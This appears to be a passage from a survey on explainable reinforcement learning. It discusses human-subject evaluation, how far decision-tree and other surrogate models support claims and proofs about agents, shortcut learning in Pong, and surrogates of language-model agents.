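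In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) recommend that every study include a group that receives no explanations. They argue that researchers rely too much on ratings of confidence or understanding, and should measure what people can do with an explanation. They propose the following tests for people who want to find faults in an agent.

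| Test | What participants do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Predict one or more of the agent's next actions | The answer may be easy to guess, and one action reveals little about a long task |
| Goal | Choose the agent's goal from a list | Researchers have to train agents with different goals |
| Sub-goal | Predict what the agent will try to achieve next | Researchers have no agreed definition of a sub-goal |
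| Counterfactual | Find a change to the state that would change the action | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation |
| Time | Answer one of the other questions while researchers time them | The measurements are very noisy |

When people work alongside an agent, Gyevnar and Towers suggest measuring the team's score and how often its members get in each other's way. They think ratings can show whether people would want to use an explanation, but they warn that people who hold strong false beliefs about an agent may do worse than people who received no explanation.

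Some of these tests need care when the explanation is a surrogate. If participants can look at a tree while they predict the next action, the test mostly measures whether they can trace a path through it. To test what they have learned about the agent, researchers would have to take the tree away, show new states and score the answers against the agent's own actions. The StarCraft II study of action influence models came closer to this, because its participants predicted the agent's actions in new clips. Gyevnar and Towers note that trees have an advantage in the counterfactual test as well, since people can run a changed state through the tree in their heads. Researchers have to check those answers against the agent's actions too.

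*XRL-Bench* (2024) favours measures that need no participants, such as fidelity and stability. It warns that relying too much on human evaluation may reward explanations for being persuasive, because people tend to prefer simple ones. This is a good objection to ratings but a weaker one to prediction tests, where a persuasive but false explanation should lead participants to wrong answers.

### Confidence without accuracy

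Towers and colleagues ran the goal test with 100 participants. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as soon as possible. Participants saw a game state with an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants also rated how well they understood each kind of explanation, from 1 to 5.

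| Explanation | Correct goal | Average rating for understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

A sentence describing the agent's next action contains the same information as a perfectly faithful surrogate's output in one state, although none of these explanations is a fitted surrogate. Participants felt they understood these sentences almost as well as the video, but they did little better than chance with them. They were confident or very confident in 220 of the 400 answers based on these sentences, and only about 28% of those 220 were correct. With the video, greater confidence generally went with greater accuracy.

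The results also show why chance is not always the right baseline. With the sentences, people identified the surviving agent 46.5% of the time, but part of this apparent success may come from a general tendency to assume that an agent wants to survive. They chose "survive" in 144 of the 400 answers, although it was correct in only 100. A group without explanations would have shown how strong this tendency was. Participants also answered only four questions about each kind of explanation, so their individual results are imprecise.

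Ratings sometimes agree with performance. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) includes what it calls a minimal experiment on short logic programs taken from trees fitted to robots' neural policies. Participants chose between two answers and were right more than half the time, and satisfaction was higher where accuracy was higher. This is some evidence that people can use such programs to understand a robot's decisions, but researchers still have to measure accuracy to know whether satisfaction reliably reflects it.

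High ratings alone are therefore hard to interpret. In *CausalXRL* (2026), for example, participants gave causal models of single situations average ratings of 4.63 for helping them understand the agents and 4.75 for reliability, apparently out of 5. These ratings are evidence that people liked and trusted the explanations, but people in Towers and colleagues' study also gave fairly high ratings to an explanation that barely helped them.

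### Finding and correcting faults

People may also want an explanation to help them improve an agent or decide when to rely on it. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), participants gave an agent feedback and then saw how its behaviour had changed. One group saw the change on the board where they had given feedback, another on a board chosen to make the contrast stand out, and a third on a random board. Overall satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, with averages of 4.98, 4.90 and 4.61.

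The first group gave the highest ratings for seeing how their feedback had changed the agent. But the contrast group was the most willing to let the trained agent act for them, and their agents also scored highest. In that group alone, the agents that participants chose to rely on scored significantly better than the ones they chose not to rely on. So the display that best helped people judge the agent was different from the one that made the effect of feedback clearest. These displays show behaviour directly instead of using a fitted model, so the study doesn't show that a surrogate would help in the same way.

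*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) also uses recordings of the agent. It lets people search for clips by describing how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between. In a highway simulation, for example, a user can ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. Users can change the search if they have a new question after watching the first clips. In a first study, people without technical training could understand and write such queries. In a second, participants with some knowledge of AI looked for faults in an agent, and did better with the search system than with a fixed selection of clips. Amitai and colleagues also observed that participants formed their own hypotheses about the agent and used the clips to test them.

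This is evidence that people can find an agent's faults without a surrogate. A policy graph or a tree might still help them find faults faster, or find ones they would not think to search for. Testing this would require giving one group the surrogate and another the search system, then counting the agent's real faults that each group finds. The study should also count the faults that people report from the surrogate but the agent does not have.

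## What a surrogate entitles us to conclude about the agent

People usually study a surrogate to learn about the agent. They reason that if the surrogate has a property and matches the agent in most tested states, then the agent has that property too. Whether this follows depends on which states the property concerns.

Suppose a decision tree fitted to a cart-pole agent matches the agent's action in 98% of tested states and always pushes right when the pole leans right. If the pole leans right in half of the tested states, the agent must push right in at least 96% of those, because even if every mismatch fell there, they would make up only 4% of them. But if the pole leans more than 5 degrees to the right in only 1% of tested states, the tree could be wrong about the agent in all of those and still have 98% fidelity. In general, if the mismatch rate is ε and a claim covers a share q of the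 tested states, the claim can be wrong in up to a fraction ε/q of the states it covers, or in all of them if ε ≥ q.

A claim that the agent never does something is harder to support because it also covers untested states. Proofs usually concern such claims.

### Proofs about VIPER's trees

A computer can check a decision tree much more easily than a network, because the tree divides the states into a limited number of boxes with one action each. Bastani and colleagues used this to examine the robustness, safety and stability of VIPER's trees.

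A policy is robust at a state if small changes to the state don't change its action. For their Atari Pong tree, Bastani and colleagues calculated how far a state's features would have to move to reach each leaf with a different action. Any change smaller than the shortest of these distances leaves the tree's action the same. At five random states, the shortest distance ranged from 0.5 to 2.8, and each calculation took less than three seconds. They also trained a separate network on the same features and checked it with Reluplex, a program for verifying networks. The checks took between 12 and 649 seconds at four of the states, and the fifth hadn't finished after an hour.

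None of these results describes the network that the tree imitates. The tree is robust to small changes in the position or speed of the ball and paddle, but the network reads the screen, so we can't infer from the tree's robustness how the network would react to a few altered pixels.

The safety check used a simplified Pong in which the player has to keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. Bastani and colleagues set out to prove that a ball starting in the upper half always returns there within 40 steps. The same argument applies after each return, so a proof for 40 steps covers a game of any length. The tree and the ball's motion both follow linear rules within each region of states, so the researchers could write the claim as a set of linear inequalities. They then used the Z3 solver to search for a starting position that violates the claim.

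The solver found the losing position mentioned earlier. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues fixed this in two alternative ways. One fix added a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the affected region. The other made the paddle slightly longer, which changes the game instead of the tree. After either fix, the solver proved that the tree never loses.

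The original network did not have this fault. A guarantee about the tree also does not extend to the network. The repaired tree provably never loses, but Bastani and colleagues point out that they cannot know whether the network has losing positions.

Their cart-pole results show the same gap more clearly. A controller is stable if it brings the system to its target and keeps it there. The network and the tree copied from it both earned the full reward of 200, but neither was stable, because the reward requires only that the pole stay up. Bastani and colleagues therefore fitted a new tree to a different controller, a standard one from control theory with a stability guarantee. They proved that this tree is stable whenever all four state variables are within 0.03 of zero. Citing that proof as evidence about the original network would credit the network with stability it is known to lack.

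The proofs are also limited in what they establish about the trees. One shows that a cart-pole tree keeps the pole up, but only for the first ten steps and under a linear approximation of the physics. The stability proof also uses an approximation.

### Trees for a team of drones

Ahmad Farooq and Kamran Iqbal tried to extend proofs about trees to the networks they were fitted to in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026). They trained simulated drones to find three targets on a 20 × 20 grid while exchanging messages. They then fitted a tree with about 1,800 tests to each drone's network and translated the trees into a probabilistic model that a verification program could analyse. With five drones, the trees matched the networks in 97.9% of held-out states. The model satisfied 16 of 18 requirements, including all five on safety.

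Farooq and Iqbal then ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes to see whether the results held for them. The table shows the probability of each event in an episode of up to 200 steps.

| Event | Model built from the trees | Networks in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Drones collide | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep the minimum distance | 97.2% | 97.8% |
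| Team reaches at least one target | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Team reaches all three targets | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Drones coordinate to reach a target | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The safety figures are close. The gaps in the last two rows are larger, probably because of where the trees and networks disagree. Of these disagreements, 68% occurred when a drone had at least three others within communication range, and only 7% occurred within two cells of another drone, where a collision is most likely.

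The agreement is an experimental result, however, and the proof does not guarantee it. Farooq and Iqbal give a worst-case bound that would:

p(network) ≤ p(tree) + Hε

Here p is the probability of a bad event, H is the number of steps and ε is the mismatch rate. If a tree and a network start in the same state and are subject to the same chance events, they go through the same states until their first mismatch, so only an episode with a mismatch can end differently. The chance of at least one mismatch in H steps is at most Hε.

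With 200 steps and a mismatch rate of 2.1%, Hε is 4.2. The bound then allows a collision probability of 420%, which rules out nothing, and Farooq and Iqbal call it vacuous. When the tree's collision rate is 0.3%, the bound guarantees a rate below 1% for the network only if Hε is below 0.007. That would require a mismatch rate below 0.0035%, or about one decision in 28,600, which is 1/600 of the actual rate.

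The model also differs from the trees. It replaces some of each tree's actions with random ones, and for each pair of drones, it represents the others by statistics from 1,000 recorded runs. It adds up the collision rates for all the pairs to get the team's rate, which is 0.41% for seven drones (21 pairs). Farooq and Iqbal estimate that errors in the statistics could add at most 1.68 percentage points, which would bring the total to 2.09%, more than twice their limit of 1%. They nevertheless conclude that the total would still be well below the limit.

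The best evidence that these networks rarely collide is therefore the 10,000 simulated episodes, which researchers could have run without fitting any trees. The trees do let a person trace the paths to collision-prone leaves and see which conditions those paths involve.

### What would carry a proof over

A proof about the surrogate's behaviour applies to the agent if the two choose the same action in every state that the agent can reach. In a small task, a program can check this completely. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) uses a tool called COOL-MC, which starts from the initial state, computes the action of the agent's network, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this until it finds no new states. A second program then calculates the exact probability of an event such as a collision. The result describes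 the network itself, so the proof doesn't need a surrogate. However, the method needs an exact model of the task and a manageable number of reachable states.

When actions are continuous, such as forces, an exact match is unrealistic, but a bound on the error can be enough. A proof about the surrogate also holds for the agent if two conditions are met. The surrogate's force must never be more than 0.1 units from the agent's in any relevant state, and the proof must still hold when an arbitrary error of up to 0.1 is added to the force at each step. A small average error is not enough, because a single large error may tip the pole over.

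Another solution is to run the tree instead of the network, as Bastani and colleagues intended. The proof then applies to the policy in use. How useful the proof is still depends on the model of the environment and on asking the right question. Kohler and colleagues say a typical question for a spacecraft lander is whether there is any state close to the ground in which the policy would push the craft downwards. They consider it an open problem to design a set of questions that covers all the risks.

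It is also possible to guarantee safety without knowing much about the agent. A shield is a program that blocks unsafe actions while the agent runs. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the risk of taking action a in state s as

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′|s, a) × risk(s′, h − 1)

where the sum runs over the next states s′, and risk(s′, h − 1) is the lowest probability of an accident that any policy could achieve over the remaining h − 1 steps. The shield allows only actions whose risk is below a chosen limit. If every action exceeds the limit, it allows only the safest one.

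Rieder and colleagues use small trees to explain why a shield restricts an agent's actions. In one example, a vehicle is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. The first tree classifies the state as critical because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away. The second shows that only braking is safe at less than 5 metres. A third diagram shows that if the vehicle kept its speed, it would reach position 5, where even braking would not prevent a collision. The shield's safety guarantee holds whatever the agent has learned, provided the model of the environment is right. The trees explain why the shield forbids an action, but not why the agent prefers one permitted action to another.

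### Symbols in place of pixels

A surrogate can match the agent's actions and still leave out part of how the agent produces them. For example, many surrogates, including VIPER's Pong tree, receive the positions of objects that the agent has to find in the pixels.

Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, automated the step from pixels to objects. Their program treats the most common colour on the screen as background and groups neighbouring pixels of the same colour into objects, called sprites. It records each sprite's position and velocity, from which a decision tree learns to predict the agent's action. Across 13 games, the trees predicted between 74% and 99% of actions correctly. When the game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, which made the episodes more varied, accuracy fell in 12 of the 13 games.

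Sieusahai and Guzdial argue that converting the screen to sprites loses no information, because the screen can be rebuilt from them, but the agent may not recognise the same objects. In Breakout, the ball and paddle have the same colour, so the program treats them as a single new object whenever they touch. In Boxing, a moving arm produces many different sprites. A tree fitted to these features may make errors that the agent does not. A tree that always receives the ball's correct position also cannot represent an agent's failure to find the ball.

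The researchers also tested whether the agent relies on the same sprites as the surrogate, this time using a set of 100 trees instead of a single one. They identified the sprites that mattered most to the trees' prediction, replaced those sprites' features with values from other states, and kept the replacement that most weakened the prediction. When they showed the agent the altered screen, it changed its action in 72% of cases on average.

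| Game | Accuracy of the single tree | Cases in which the agent changed its action |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 98.0% | 94.6% |
| Asterix | 95.7% | 40.6% |
| Gopher | 93.5% | 46.8% |
| Boxing | 74.1% | 86.0% |

This test gives better evidence about the agent's reasons than accuracy does, and the two measures clearly differ. In Asterix, the tree nearly always predicted the right action, but changing the supposedly important sprites usually did not change what the agent did. The test lacks a control, though. Sieusahai and Guzdial did not report how often the agent changes its action when unimportant sprites move, so some of the 72% may be a reaction to any unusual screen.

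### A shortcut in Pong

An agent may follow a rule that works only under the conditions of its training. In Atari Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, with a small delay. Their vertical positions have a correlation above 0.99, so an agent can play well by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, discovered this using a surrogate. They trained a small network on the positions of objects and the distances between them, then used VIPER to convert it into a decision tree. On the path they examined, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

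Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible, although it still played. Both the object-based agents and ordinary agents that read pixels dropped to the level of random play. Saliency maps had not revealed the problem, since for the ordinary agents they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seem like sensible things to track. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the inputs and retrained, the agents could play whether the opponent was visible or not.

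*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already reported a similar failure in a custom version of Pong. An agent trained against an opponent that always tracked the ball did no better than random against a human player, or against an opponent that tracked the ball only some of the time. The paper suggests the agent had been using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball.

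Fidelity in normal games could not have exposed the shortcut, because a tree that follows the ball and a tree that follows the opponent's paddle would choose almost the same actions. The choice of features can even hide the fault completely. Bastani and colleagues gave their Pong tree the movements of the ball and the agent's own paddle, but not those of the opponent's paddle. If their network had learned the shortcut, the tree would have replaced it with a reasonable rule about the ball, and the tree's perfect score would not have revealed the fault.

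Similar failures occur in Atari games other than Pong. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on simplified versions of the games they were trained on. The agents' scores fell sharply across several training algorithms and network types, which the researchers attribute to reliance on shortcuts.

Delfosse and colleagues knew what to change because the tree pointed to the opponent's paddle. Without such a clue, a tester may have to search blindly. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, rarely triggered behaviour is difficult to find by querying a black-box policy. For instance, if an agent misbehaves for only one combination of 30 true-or-false features, a randomly chosen state has less than one chance in a billion of revealing the misbehaviour.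 A surrogate fitted to the policy's responses would almost certainly omit it, and the surrogate's measured fidelity would still be perfect.

### Planning inside the network

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Researchers have trained networks to play it by trial and error, without giving them a planning procedure, and some seem to have learned to plan.

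*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) decodes an agent's planned moves, square by square, from its network's memory. In some positions, the first layer already contained a complete plan for solving the puzzle. In others, the decoded plan contained mistakes, which the researchers suspect are intermediate steps of a search in which the network considers variations. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces the planning through a recurrent Sokoban network's weights and activity over time, and reports similar results for four other independently trained networks.

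A tree fitted to such an agent would map each arrangement of boxes to the next move. Even if it predicted every recorded move, it would not contain the plan, and this matters for predictions. Earlier work found that these networks do better when given extra computing time before they move. A planner may also solve an arrangement it has never seen, whereas a tree can only apply the tests it learned from other arrangements.

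Researchers have a name for this distinction. Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, explain that external fidelity is how well a surrogate's outputs match the original model's, and internal fidelity is how well its decision process matches. One way to estimate internal fidelity is to rank the input features by their importance to each model and compare the rankings with Kendall's τ:

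τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

With four features there are six pairs. If five pairs are in the same order in both models' rankings and one is reversed, τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The power-grid tree described earlier would probably score badly, since it relied mainly on busbar connections and the agent on line loads. But even a perfect score would not show that two models work alike. A Sokoban tree and a planning network might both depend most on the positions of the boxes but use them in different ways.

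### When several explanations fit

Two policies can behave identically but rely on different features, so we cannot tell from behaviour alone which features an agent uses. Gross and colleagues showed this by calculating an optimal policy for a task and training several networks to copy it, each from a different random starting point. They used COOL-MC to find networks that chose the same action in every reachable state, then measured how strongly each input influenced each network, and found that the rankings differed. They give the example of two policies that always act alike, although one depends most on the fuel level and the other on the position. This is called the Rashomon effect, in which models that fit the same data equally well can rely on different features.

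Two networks can produce the same recorded behaviour through different inner workings. A tree fitted to that behaviour would be the same for both networks, so its account of the inner workings could not be right about both. The difference can also matter in practice. In Gross and colleagues' experiments, combining several such networks gave better results in altered environments than using individual ones, which implies that the networks no longer all acted alike there.

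Several surrogates can fit one agent equally well. In Pong, "follow the ball" and "follow the opponent's paddle" both describe the recorded play. A researcher can check for this by fitting the surrogate many times, with different samples of the data and different sets of features, and seeing which statements recur. This is the old criterion of consistency from rule extraction. It helps, but if every version lacks the same feature, they will all give the same wrong explanation. To choose between the two explanations in Pong, a researcher has to move the ball and the paddle independently and see which one the agent follows.

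### An action, a policy or a named behaviour

Some of these difficulties come from asking a surrogate to explain too much. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) argue that most explanations in this field concern either a single action or the whole policy, and that people often want something in between. They give the example of a music service that works well except that it answers 10% of requests with the same song. The pattern needs explaining, but no single choice of that song is wrong, and an account of the whole policy would mostly concern requests that cause no trouble.

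They define a behaviour measure as any function m(π) that takes a policy and returns a number, with higher numbers meaning that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. For tailgating, their measure is

m(π) = average of 1 − π(slow down | o)

where the average covers a fixed collection of observations o in which another car is close ahead. The measure is 0 if the agent always slows down in these situations and 1 if it never does.

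Rachum and colleagues suggest how researchers could adapt three existing methods to explain behaviours, for example by calculating which training experiences raised or lowered m(π), but they do not provide a method of their own. They also built a driving simulator and defined a measure of collision-prone driving from six hand-picked situations.

The idea is useful for testing surrogates because it ties fidelity to a particular claim. If another car is close ahead in 2% of recorded states, a tree with 98% fidelity could be wrong in every one of them. Comparing m(σ) for the tree with m(π) for the agent would show whether the tree tailgates as much as the agent does. Checking the tree's action against the agent's in each situation would also catch errors that cancel out in the average. If the tree passes, a reader has some reason to trust its account of tailgating, even if it describes lane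 changes poorly.

Choosing the observations is difficult, as Rachum and colleagues acknowledge. One agent may start to overtake when the car ahead is 20 metres away and another at 10 metres. Measuring only at 20 metres would make it seem that the second agent rarely overtakes. Some behaviours also consist of several actions in sequence. And people can only measure behaviours they have thought of. Nobody would have measured how closely a Pong agent follows its opponent's paddle without first suspecting that it did so. A surrogate of the whole policy can suggest what to measure, and the measurement can then show whether the agent behaves as suspected.

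### Surrogates of language-model agents

Researchers have begun to fit surrogates to agents that use language models to write text and operate software tools. The smallest decisions are the easiest to copy. *Indirect tipping* (2026) simulates large groups of agents that each repeatedly choose from a fixed set of labels. Generating text for every choice would take a lot of computation, so the paper replaces the language model with a table. For each state of an agent's memory, the table lists the model's probability for each permitted label, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the model gives the only two permitted labels probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, the table lists 0.75 and 0.25.

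The table takes its probabilities directly from the model in each memory state, so there is little room for error within that narrow setting. But replacing even one label with a different word can change the model's probabilities and make the table wrong, and a different language model needs a different table. The table also doesn't explain why the model assigns a higher probability to one label than another.

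For agents that carry out long tasks, surrogates describe much less. The finite-state machines that Cho and colleagues fitted keep only a label for each step. Such a machine can show that an agent edited a file after searching, but not whether the edit was a correct repair or a harmful change. Their method also deletes any transition that occurred only once, unless it is the only way out of a state. This makes the machine simpler but removes the rare events that a safety auditor might most want to see.

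These machines can still help predict an agent's behavior, including which runs will fail, even if they don't resemble its reasoning. On the best of Cho and colleagues' data sets, a randomly chosen failing run received a higher estimated risk of failure than a randomly chosen successful one 94% of the time. The machines could also rank unfinished runs of a programming agent by risk, which would let an operator stop a failing run early. On all eight data sets, a language model given the machine as background information predicted an agent's next step better than one given a competing summary.

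### Using a surrogate to find faults

A surrogate with known accuracy can help an operator anticipate what an agent will do in familiar conditions, even if it doesn't explain why the agent does it. It becomes misleading only when people use it for states or questions it hasn't been tested on.

Surrogates are also better suited to finding an agent's faults than to ruling them out. If a tree has a losing position, a developer can put the agent in that position and watch what it does. The test may take only seconds, so a false alarm wastes little time. Bastani and colleagues found the losing position in their simplified Pong, but the network could handle it. Delfosse and colleagues found a suspicious comparison between two paddles, and ordinary Pong agents had the same weakness. In both cases the surrogate helped researchers choose what to test, but they had to observe the agent to learn whether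 it shared the fault. If a proof shows that the tree has no losing positions, the developer would have to test the agent in every position to confirm that it has none either.

This defence depends on stating the limits precisely. A careful description of the power-grid tree would say, "In states where at least one line carries more than 85% of its limit, the tree predicts the agent's most probable action 78.3% of the time. Always guessing the same action in those states would probably be right at least 68% of the time. The tree and the agent appear to rely on different inputs." Saying only that "the tree explains the grid controller with 78% fidelity" invites too much trust. With the fuller description, an engineer could decide when to consult the tree and would know not to cite it as the agent's reason for switching a line.
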